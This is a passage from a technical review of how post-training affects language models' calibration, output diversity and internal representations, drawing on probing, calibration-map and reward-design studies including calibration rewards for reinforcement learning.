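|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| Olmo 2 7B Instruct | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

Across these three models and five datasets, the map halved the average ECE, but the results were often weaker than on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, Llama's ECE fell only from 0.453 to 0.249. Larger models did better, and a 72B version of Qwen2.5 reached 0.050 on TriviaQA.

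Olmo 2 has public weights for each stage of post-training. Before the map was applied, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR. The map reduced these to 0.058, 0.027 and 0.031. Good calibration was therefore recoverable after every stage, but RLVR had added only 0.016 to the error, so these results are weak evidence of what heavier reinforcement learning might destroy.

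Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration information is "not entirely lost during post-training". The map is stronger evidence for this than direct scoring. It was not trained on the test questions, so any information about which ones were difficult had to come from the post-trained model's hidden states. It also worked about as well on datasets it was not trained on, whereas a temperature fitted to correct answers on one dataset raised ECE by an average of 0.089 when applied to another.

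The map is still powerful, with about 16.8 million parameters for Llama 3.1 8B, and the base model's output layer adds many more. Hidden states carry a lot of information about a question's topic and wording, which the map might combine into an estimate of difficulty that the post-trained model never computed. Training the same kind of map on hidden states from an unrelated model would be a useful control. If that worked equally well, the map's success would reflect the questions more than anything post-training preserved.

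ECE can also make the repair look more informative than it is. A base model may give low probability to an assistant's phrasing, which would lower its confidence in every answer and so improve the ECE of any overconfident model. The Brier scores suggest this matters. On TriviaQA, Llama's Brier score was 0.185 with the map, 0.172 with the base model's probabilities for its answers, and 0.170 with a single temperature fitted to correct answers. Rescaling Llama's own outputs therefore worked about as well as using the base model.

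MMLU gives stronger evidence for hidden information. With a fitted temperature, Llama had a Brier score of 0.202, compared with 0.150 for the map. Llama's ECE was only 0.031, so the difference in Brier score must be mostly discrimination. This suggests that the hidden states distinguished questions the model got right from those it got wrong better than the output probabilities did. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers averaged the output probabilities over all the tokens in a reply, which can blur the signal from the answer itself.

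### Probes and stated confidence

Researchers can also train a probe, usually a simple linear formula, to predict from the hidden states whether the model will answer correctly. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such probes were better calibrated than the confidence that open models stated. The probes worked best in the middle layers, around 16 to 24, and often became worse in the final ones. We would expect this pattern if the network computes a useful estimate but uses it poorly when writing a percentage.

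In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were right. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. Miao and Ungar trained a second probe to predict the confidence that the model would state. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the hidden states, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). They conclude that the model contains information about its accuracy but fails to express it in its stated confidence.

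That conclusion may be right, but it does not show what post-training preserves, because the detailed probe results come from a base model. The gap between internal accuracy and stated confidence therefore existed before any post-training. To connect the finding to instruct models, Miao and Ungar took the direction for stated confidence from each base model and added it to the hidden states of the instruct version. Llama's average stated confidence, normally 87.8%, fell to 11.4% when they shifted the hidden states one way along this direction and rose to 95.8% when they shifted them the other way. The mechanism that controls stated confidence had evidently survived post-training, but the experiment does not test whether the instruct model still has an accurate internal estimate that this mechanism could use.

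A probe may also detect that a question is difficult in general, rather than that this particular model doesn't know the answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different pretraining data. They trained each model to predict which questions a model could answer, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The difference was small, which suggests that much of what such predictors learn is general difficulty.

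Guo, Gu and colleagues (*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, 2026) trained a model to state its confidence more accurately, then examined how much its internals had changed. They used GRPO with a reward that depended on both the answer and the stated confidence. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, as well as to lower its confidence overall.

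Training left the overall arrangement of hidden states almost unchanged in every layer at the positions where the model wrote its confidence. The next-token probabilities changed mainly on the digits of the confidence score and hardly at all on the reasoning before them. Guo and colleagues infer that the model already had a weak confidence signal and that training made it better at translating that signal into a number.

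The missing uncertainty could plausibly still be inside the model, but a small new signal could also leave the overall arrangement almost unchanged. Training gave the model a lot of feedback on which of its answers were right, so some of the improvement may be new learning. Rescaling alone did not match this improvement. On five sets of factual questions, 69% of wrong answers still had confidence above 50% after rescaling with one temperature, and 53% did when the temperature varied with the input, compared with 3% for the trained model.

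### Asking for variety

Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but it can reduce overconfidence, as when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer into the user's message. It can also make outputs more varied. The best-known method, verbalized sampling (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A program then picks one joke at random according to the stated probabilities.

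Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers and their probabilities. A model asked for one joke gives the same joke again and again, while even the most typical list of five jokes contains five different ones. VentureBeat, reporting on the method, wrote that preference training suppresses a model's underlying knowledge but does not erase it. The method shows that the model can still produce less typical jokes, but not that the base model's probabilities survive. A list discourages repetition, so even a model that gave the same joke 99.9% of the time when asked for one would have to find four more. To show that the base model's distribution had returned, one would have to compare the stated probabilities with how often the base model gives each answer.

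The extra variety from verbalized sampling seems to come mostly from asking for a list, so the probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that only asks for all the answers, and measured coverage, the share of possible answers that a model produces. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% with probabilities and 92.4% without, while GPT-4o covered 87.2% with probabilities and 92.8% without.

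Prompting also restores varied wording more easily than varied ideas. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) had models write feedback on essays and create mathematics problems. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, asking for diversity reduced the overlap in wording by 33.6% and the similarity in meaning by 28.0%. The kinds of feedback and mathematical task hardly changed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that simple rewordings of the prompt raised measured diversity across 15 models and 12 topics, but did not establish whether the answers remained as good.

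These prompts appear unable to recover some of the variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored the base model's weights in some layers of post-trained models. This made answers to open-ended questions more varied while keeping most of them correct, and it still helped when the models were already using verbalized sampling. Because the restored weights came from the base model, the improvement is not evidence that the post-trained weights had kept that variety.

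### When a model stops following the request

Verbalized sampling is a way to request variety in general. A harder test is to ask for one particular answer that training has discouraged. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) separated two effects that are easy to confuse. A model may favour one view when the prompt specifies none, which they call default collapse, and it may also become less able to express another view on request, which they call steerability loss.

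The researchers used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained separate copies of each model towards each side of six values. They used SFT on all three models, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama. At regular points in training, they asked the models to answer new questions in three ways: without guidance, according to the side favoured in training, and according to the opposing side.

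At first, prompts could easily steer the models towards either side. As training continued, the models chose the favoured side by default and increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to take the opposing one. A weaker KL anchor made this worse under both RLHF and DPO. The effect also appeared on topics the training questions had not covered.

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether steering failed because the models could not identify the requested answer or because they identified it but would not give it. They described one side of the value and asked the models which of the two answers expressed it. The models' ability to recognise the right answer declined about as fast as their steerability, and steering rarely succeeded on questions where recognition failed. The models recognised the view but refused outright to follow it in only a small share of the failures.

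The models may still have understood collectivism despite their wrong answers on the recognition test. They had learned from multiple-choice questions to pick one side's answer, and the recognition test was also multiple choice, so a strong habit of picking that side would produce wrong answers on both tests. When the researchers removed the answer options, some models that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words. That ability also declined, but later in training.

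Dierking and colleagues took the final Llama models, whose recognition and steerability had fallen to near zero, and fine-tuned them only on recognition questions from the training set. After a few updates, both abilities exceeded 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to attend to that kind of instruction. The correct labels also contained information about both sides. But such a rapid and general recovery is hard to explain if the models had to learn the values from scratch.

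These results are consistent with the success of verbalized sampling. Ordinary post-training combines many goals, whereas this experiment pushed hard towards one side of one value, and the prompts asked for different things. Together, the results show that prompting can prove an ability is still there, but not that it is gone. Recovery is not always this quick. In the 2024 text-prediction experiments, RLHF models stayed behind their base models even after further training on ordinary text.

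### Facts that sampling did not reveal

Reinforcement learning can also bring out knowledge that a model rarely expresses. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a correctness reward to train three instruct models to answer factual questions without writing any reasoning. They removed test questions that asked about the same fact as a training question, so the models could not have learned the test answers from the reward.

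Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 22.8% to 36.9% for Olmo 2 7B and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. Training the models to imitate correct answers helped much less, and slightly lowered Llama's score, to 29.5%. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original models also helped little, so the correct answer was often among the 32 but outnumbered by a wrong one.

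To see which facts reinforcement learning recovered, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question the original model got wrong. Reinforcement learning corrected the answers to about 52% of the questions with 9 to 16 correct samples, and about 84% of those with at least 65. It also corrected between 6% and 13% of the answers to questions with no correct samples.

An answer that never appears in 128 samples may still have a noticeable probability. An answer with a 1% chance on each attempt will be missing from all 128 about 28% of the time. The trained models' success rate with one or two attempts often matched the original models' rate with 16 or 32, and most of the gap between them had closed by 256 attempts. This suggests training moved existing answers up the ranking and added few or no new facts.

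Facts that looked absent were also the most useful to train on. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up only about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full improvement. Over many rounds of sampling, a correct answer occasionally appeared, and the reward then made it more likely. Training did not improve accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Llama's accuracy fell from 5.4% to 4.7%, and the other two models barely changed. If the models had merely learned to guess better or to phrase answers in a way that suited the grader, we would expect some improvement on SimpleQA too.

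This is the clearest evidence of retained knowledge among these repairs, because neither a base model nor the training labels supplied the recovered facts. Training may have taught the models general habits, such as which reading of an ambiguous question to choose, but the answers had to be in the weights already. However, the study measured accuracy and not calibration, so it is not evidence about uncertainty. A model that answers correctly more often can still be just as confident when it is wrong. All three models had also been post-trained before the experiment, so the results cannot show whether that earlier training made the models produce these facts less often or whether the base models rarely produced them either.

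## How can erased knowledge be told apart from knowledge that is kept but unused?

In an ordinary language model, it is hard to tell whether post-training has removed knowledge or left it unused, because nobody knows exactly what the base model represented or which of those representations made no difference to the reward. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (October 2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues avoid both problems by training small networks on artificial sequences. They can calculate the correct probabilities at every step and list, before post-training begins, the distinctions that the reward ignores.

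### Belief states in transformers

The sequences come from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step, and an observer sees only the tokens. The observer's belief state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. Write it as a row $\eta$ of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and let the matrix $T^{(x)}$ hold the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from one state to another. After token $x$ the new belief is

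$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, applied one token at a time.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each position in the cycle a probability of one third, and the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After seeing a 1 and then a 0, the observer knows that the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. The prediction for the next token is unchanged, but the probability that the token after it is a 1 rises from 50% to 75%. Two belief states can therefore give the same prediction for the next token but different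 predictions for later ones.

They trained small transformers to predict the next token of processes like this, then looked for a linear formula that turns the network's activations into the correct belief state. They found one, even for a process with 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true beliefs, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (the share of variation explained, where 1 is perfect), but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions, with an $R^2$ of 0.31, so the network had learned more than its training task directly tested. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that the attention layers of such networks carry out a partial version of the Bayesian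 update, in parallel across the sequence.

Large language models do something similar with processes they have never seen. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief state with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the represented belief with another, the model's predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. However, the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, and next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so it is unresolved whether the part of the belief that the next token does not depend on influences the models' later predictions.

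### A reward that ignores part of the state

In the worlds that Li, Zheng and colleagues built, each hidden state pairs a task variable with a nuisance variable. If we picture the tokens as the letters A, a, B, b, C and c, the task variable mostly determines the letter and the nuisance variable influences its case. The nuisance variable has three settings, which produce nearly always capitals, nearly always lower case, or either with equal probability. A network has to track both variables to predict the sequence well. In post-training, it must sometimes choose a token, and it earns a reward of 1 if the letter matches the task variable, regardless of case.

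Two beliefs that give the three letters the same probabilities then earn the same reward, even if they differ in other ways. The set of all such differences is the reward-null kernel. Some of them affect the prediction of the next token, as when one observer expects capitals and another expects lower case. Others don't show up until later tokens. For example, an observer who is sure that the case is random and one who thinks the two steady settings are equally likely both give a capital a 50% chance. But after one capital, the second observer gives another capital a chance of more than 80%, while the first still gives it 50%.

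For each kind of distinction, the researchers take three measurements and divide them by the base model's values, so 1 means no change:

- *Decodability* ($R$) is how well a linear probe recovers the distinction from the activations.
- *Use* ($U$) is how much the network's decision changes when the distinction changes. The researchers wrote thousands of pairs of sequences with the same letters but different cases. The correct probabilities for the letters are identical within a pair, so any difference in the decision must come from case. This test needs no probe.
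- *Variance share* ($A$) is how much of the variation in the activations goes with the distinction.

| Fate | Decodability | Use | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | falls | falls | falls |
| Rerouted | stays | falls | may change |
| Rescaled | stays | stays | falls |

### Why a compressed spectrum proves no loss

Earlier work had mostly measured something closer to the third quantity. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) split a network's activations into independent directions and calculated the share $p_i$ of the total variance along each one. The list of variances is called the spectrum. They summarised it by its effective rank,

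$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr),$$

which is roughly the number of directions in real use. In a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, SFT and DPO raised the effective rank and RLVR lowered it. RLVR also lowered pass@256 on a mathematics benchmark, and they suggest that compression may explain why reinforcement learning reduces exploration.

Effective rank can fall without any loss of information. Suppose two directions each carry half the variance, so the effective rank is 2. If one is shrunk tenfold and the next layer multiplies it by ten, its variance falls a hundredfold, its share drops to about 1% and the effective rank drops to 1.06, but the network computes exactly what it did before. Li, Zheng and colleagues prove that any invertible change of this kind leaves the computation unchanged. They also made such changes to a trained network, changing the variance share of the unrewarded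 distinctions 20- to 100-fold. Neither the decodability of those distinctions nor their effect on decisions changed. The effective rank sometimes rose, by a factor of up to 1.7.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues themselves found that directions with little variance carry a lot of information. OLMo 2 7B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 97.0% to 15.5% when they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, but was 96.6% when they removed only those ten.

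The type of probe matters for the same reason. Many researchers fit probes with a penalty on large weights, but reading a shrunken direction requires large weights. When Li, Zheng and colleagues shrank the unrewarded part of a perfectly represented belief to 3% of its size, an ordinary least-squares probe still had an $R^2$ of 0.954, but the $R^2$ of a penalised probe fell to 0.139, which would have looked like erasure.

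### What happened to the small models

The main experiments used four-layer transformers that predicted the sequences almost perfectly after pretraining. Post-training lasted 5,000 steps, except in the last two rows of this table, where it lasted 50,000. All values are relative to the base model:

| Training | Visible part, decodability | Invisible part, decodability | Use | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
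| Reward, strong anchor (β = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reward, weaker anchor (β = 0.04), or DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Reward, no anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| SFT | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| SFT, strong weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Reward, β = 0.04, strong weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

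The variance share fell in every row, whether or not the information was kept. Across all experiments, it fell below a tenth of the base model's value in 172 runs, and decodability stayed at 0.9 or higher in 153 of them.

The clearest case of rerouting comes from comparing SFT with strongly anchored training, which reached almost the same reward (0.693 and 0.691). After SFT, the visible distinctions were still 98% as decodable as in the base model, but the decision's sensitivity to unrewarded distinctions had fallen to 0.15. After anchored training, that sensitivity was still 1.00, so a higher reward cannot explain why it fell under SFT. The SFT model also still used the distinctions when it predicted the next token of the sequence instead of choosing an answer, with a sensitivity to case that was 0.56 of the base model's.

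The difference comes from the example answers. The demonstrator knew the right letter and always wrote the same token for it, so the SFT model learned to ignore case when answering. An anchored model keeps the base model's odds of "A" versus "a", which depend on the preceding text. If the case in the examples had followed the preceding text, the SFT model would presumably have learned to keep using that text to choose the case. This fits the evidence from Olmo 3 that broader SFT data preserves more diversity.

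As described earlier, the small transformers without an anchor settled on one token per letter, whatever came before. Their use score of 0.53 to 0.67 seems high for such rigid behaviour because it compares log-probabilities. A change from 99.9% to 99% is large on that scale but almost never affects the output. The label "rerouted" therefore fits these models' choices better than their scores.

The invisible part was almost completely erased only in a stress test with very strong weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so whatever the training objective does not maintain fades. The decodability of the invisible part after SFT was 0.69 at 10,000 steps, 0.30 at 30,000 and 0.001 at 50,000, while the visible part survived. With an anchor and the same weight decay, the model kept 0.64 of the invisible part, or 0.79 if training also continued on next-token prediction.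 These long runs used only one seed each.

The researchers conclude that erasure needs pressure beyond the reward. However, the invisible part also shrank during unanchored training without weight decay, from 0.77 after 5,000 steps to 0.63 after 50,000, and was still shrinking, so much longer training might erase it too. In an anchored model with β = 0.04, it held steady at 0.95.

### Distinctions that are needed later

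Information that doesn't affect reward now may still be needed to earn reward later. Suppose there are two hidden bits, the reward depends only on the first, and each token shows only whether the two are equal. An observer who knows the second bit can work out the first from the next token, but one who has forgotten the second bit learns nothing about the first.

Li, Zheng and colleagues built a world of this kind and tested GRUs, recurrent networks that carry a memory from token to token and can't look back at the text. After every type of post-training, the GRUs still used the unrewarded variable to update their memory, at 0.75 to 1.13 times the base model's level. In a world where the two variables were independent, about half of the invisible part was still decodable from the memory after SFT, but its influence on later predictions had fallen to 1% of the base model's level. A transformer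 has less need to keep such information because it can recompute it from the earlier text.

All these networks had learned the hidden state in pretraining. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) found that reward alone often fails to teach it. Allchin trained agents from scratch to steer a hidden machine into a winning state when they controlled only some of the moves. In one class of machines, no move takes two different states to the same next state, so the agent has to keep an exact count from the start. On 86 of 103 new machines of this class, the hidden state could not be adequately decoded from the trained agent. Most of these agents also earned little reward, and agents rarely earned high reward without a decodable state.

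### Tests on Qwen models

Li, Zheng and colleagues then repeated the in-context experiment of Balcells and colleagues on three pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Post-training changed the peak $R^2$ of the belief state by at most 0.05. The invisible part changed by at most 0.06, except in three cases in the smallest model. The effective rank of the later half of the network fell by 12% to 19%, but the invisible part's share of the variance rose by 9% to 40%, so the compression happened in other directions.

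This confirms that a falling effective rank is an unreliable sign of lost information. The result is weaker evidence about what real post-training preserves, because Qwen's developers did not train the models on these artificial sequences. The models' general ability to track a hidden process survived, but specific knowledge that the developers' rewards did not cover might not have.

To control the reward, the researchers trained two Qwen base models with GRPO on a version of the letter task with six letters in three classes of two. The reward depended only on the class. With $\beta$ at 0.3 or higher, the log-odds between equally rewarded letters overshot and then returned to the base model's values within 1,000 steps. At $\beta = 0.04$, the log-odds grew six- to ninefold. The researchers continued one of these runs, and its log-odds took between 4,000 and 10,000 steps to return. A short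 run with a weak anchor can therefore look like a run with no anchor.

Without an anchor, the Qwen models' log-odds grew ten- to twentyfold. A tenfold increase turns a 60/40 preference between two equally good answers into about 98/2. If the base model preferred "A" in one context and "a" in another, an unanchored Qwen model became nearly certain of "A" in the first and "a" in the second, while an unanchored small transformer chose the same answer in both. The two failures look alike on a single prompt, but Qwen's answers still depended on the context. If all of Qwen's log-odds had grown by exactly the same factor, a single temperature would restore the original probabilities.

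Li, Zheng and colleagues trace the difference to two tendencies that compete during training. Policy-gradient updates strengthen whichever of two equally rewarded answers the model already prefers in a given context. But because the network shares its weights across contexts, a slight overall lean towards one answer can also grow in all of them at once. In the small transformers, the first tendency led briefly, but the shared lean overtook it before the reward levelled off. It did so in all 48 repeat runs in the main world. Training only the output layer prevented the collapse, so the cause lies in the shared layers. In Qwen, the shared lean never took over. Training for longer or training a different set of weights did not change the direction in either kind of model, and the researchers leave open why large pretrained models behave differently.

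In all the Qwen runs, the unrewarded distinctions each stayed at least as decodable as before. Their variance shares rose to between 1.1 and 2.8 times the base value when preferences were amplified, and fell to between 0.33 and 0.49 times the base value when an anchor of 0.3 preserved the preferences. Someone looking only at variance would have concluded that the anchored models had lost more.

### The cost of shrinking

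A smaller variance share makes no difference to what a network computes, but it makes the information harder to use in later training. Li, Zheng and colleagues froze each post-trained network and trained a new linear output layer on a task that depended on the nuisance variable. They counted the steps needed to reach 95% of the attainable reward:

| Starting network | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Base model | 154–244 |
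| After anchored training | 233–432 |
| After unanchored training | 943–1,932, or more than 2,000 |
| After SFT | more than 2,000 |

With plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn to read a direction is inversely proportional to the variance along it, so a direction with 200 times less variance takes about 200 times as many steps. In one network whose variance had fallen by that factor, a probe could still recover the nuisance belief with an $R^2$ of 0.93, but the new output layer learned no faster than it did on an untrained network. A network can therefore keep a distinction and still be as slow to relearn its use as to learn something new.

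Training the whole network usually helps, because it can enlarge the shrunken direction again. But two kinds of post-trained network still learned the task more slowly than an untrained one. After long training with strong weight decay, the networks needed 934 to 1,143 steps, compared with 429 from scratch.

This could help explain why the RLHF models in *Predicting vs. Acting* stayed behind their base models after further training on ordinary text. The models might have kept the relevant distinctions at a very small scale, which would make recovery slow and look like erasure. This is only a possibility, because the small-network experiments also show that full retraining often avoids the problem. Unpenalised probes and a measurement of variance share could test it on the public Llama 2 and OLMo models. Fast recovery, as in the models Dierking and colleagues retrained, is easier to interpret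 because it suggests that the information was present and large enough to read.

### Evidence from ordinary tasks

Post-training on real tasks differs from these worlds in ways that could change the results. In the worlds, each decision is a single token that doesn't affect the network's next input, whereas an agent's actions change its later observations. The probes are linear, so they would count information stored in a more complicated form as erased. The largest models had 4 billion parameters. The researchers say that the size of these effects in post-training on natural tasks has not been measured. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment yet, but several recent studies examine similar questions on more natural tasks.

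*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six base models and their post-trained versions on whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The score, $d'$, is the distance between the two groups of texts in standard deviations. Zero is chance, and a negative value means the ranking is backwards. Probes separated the groups well in every model, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 even on very short chat messages. The models' own answers were often near chance or below it, and post-training lowered their $d'$ by an average of 0.34.

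Post-training can also connect knowledge to answers. Laubrock gave the same models true and false statements containing a negation, such as that a city is not in a given country. Probes on the base models recovered the truth perfectly, but the answers of one base model, Apertus, were worse than chance, with a $d'$ of −0.88. After SFT, its answers were perfect too. To locate the change, Laubrock swapped activations between the base and SFT versions of two models. From the middle layers upwards, the change was mostly in the positions after the text or statement, where the model forms its answer. In lower layers, the representation of the text had sometimes changed too, so not all of the effect was rerouting.

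One of Laubrock's tests bears directly on calibration. If a model learns that 80% of the texts are by an AI, rather than 20%, its log-odds for "AI" should rise by $\ln 16 = 2.77$. The base models' log-odds rose by only 6% to 51% of that amount. In five of the six post-trained models, they rose by 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount, so these models still used the information but gave it too much weight.

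In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal directions associated with two faults, repetition and telling users what they want to hear. SFT moved these directions substantially, while reward training mostly left them in place and changed how strongly the model used them. This agrees with the finding that reward training seldom erases anything. But a direction can move without its information being lost. In the small transformers of Li, Zheng and colleagues, even anchored reward training rotated the unrewarded directions by 20 to 77 degrees. A probe fitted to the base model then failed, but a newly fitted one recovered the information intact. Some of the apparent rewriting after SFT could therefore be the same knowledge in a new position.

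The hardest part is measuring whether a real model uses what it knows. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied how Olmo 3 7B adds numbers, looking for the digit that one column carries to the next. Probes recovered the carry about equally well after SFT and after the later DPO and RLVR stages. Dalton then tried to change the carry inside the network on 64 pairs of problems where this should change one digit of the answer. The best method produced the expected answer in 1.6% of cases for the SFT model and 12.5% for the final one. The model may not use the carry that the probes found, or the intervention may have missed the place where it does.

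Li, Zheng and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using paired sequences, which change the input but not the network. This works only because the researchers know exactly which changes to the text leave the rewarded answer's probabilities unchanged. Nobody yet knows how to write such a pair for a question about medicine or a long programming task.

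## Can a model be trained for success and calibration together?

Post-training often leaves information about uncertainty inside the network, so further training might teach a model to express it. Whether this would lower accuracy depends on whether overconfidence is necessary for competence or only a result of the usual reward.

RLVR usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected reward of $p$, whether the model derived it carefully or guessed, and whatever confidence it states. Declining to answer gets 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward even when the guess has only a 5% chance of being right.

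### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model write a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

and averaging over the two outcomes gives an expected reward of

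$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence equals $p$. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the expected reward is 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p^2$, so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. The second needed checking because a Brier penalty alone would encourage deliberately wrong answers. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence has no penalty, while an answer given with an honest 70% confidence has an average penalty of 0.21. Under the combined reward, the deliberately wrong answer earns 0, which is less than the expected reward for an answer with any chance of being right and an honest confidence.

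The logarithmic loss used in pretraining would fail here, even though it is also a proper scoring rule. If the model gave an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and stated that probability, its expected reward would be 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. It would do better to write something wrong and state 0%, for a reward of 0. The same is true whenever the answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Giving correctness more weight shrinks this range but never removes it, because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. The proof works for bounded scoring rules, such as the Brier score.

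The penalty does not encourage varied answers. In the earlier example, A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. With calibrated confidences, the expected reward is 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, so a model that answers A with probability $x$ has an expected reward of $0.16 + 0.20x$. Under the ordinary reward it was $0.40 + 0.20x$, which rises just as steeply with $x$. The best policy under RLCR is still to answer A every time, but now with a stated confidence of 60%, and all the uncertainty would have to be expressed in that number.

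### RLCR against ordinary reinforcement learning

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, by GRPO without a KL anchor. One set of runs used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. The researchers removed none, one or both of the paragraphs that held those facts, so the model had good reason to be unsure about many questions. Another set of runs used 15,000 mathematics problems. They then tested the models on the training task and on five or six benchmarks of other kinds.

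| Training task | Method | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
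| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on the training tasks by at most one percentage point and made the model's stated confidence much better calibrated. Ordinary reinforcement learning also lowered ECE on the training tasks relative to the base model, because the model made fewer mistakes, so the paper's summary that it hurts calibration is too simple. But the model trained on HotpotQA with the ordinary reward got 37% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.37, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. On other tasks, its accuracy hardly changed and its ECE rose.

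Most of RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA came from lowering confidence in general. The ordinary model had a Brier score of 0.37, and RLCR reached 0.21. Stating 62% for every answer would have given 0.235. The rest of the improvement came from better separating correct answers from incorrect ones. RLCR's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.50 for the ordinary model's. The ordinary model's token probabilities for its answers did slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.72, but they were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36. After ordinary training, the token probabilities therefore still held useful information that the model's stated confidence did not reflect. On the other benchmarks, RLCR's stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the ordinary model's token probabilities, at 0.68 against 0.60.

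Extra reasoning explains little of RLCR's advantage in calibration. When the researchers asked the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

RLCR still leaves large calibration errors on unfamiliar tasks, where the confidences its models gave to incompatible answers often added up to more than 100%. A version that began with a short round of SFT had the lowest ECE of the mathematics-trained models on other tasks (0.18), but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the base model's. The base model's stated confidence was also very poorly calibrated, so these runs do not measure how much calibration a reward destroys in a model that starts out calibrated.

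### A proof that accuracy and calibration conflict

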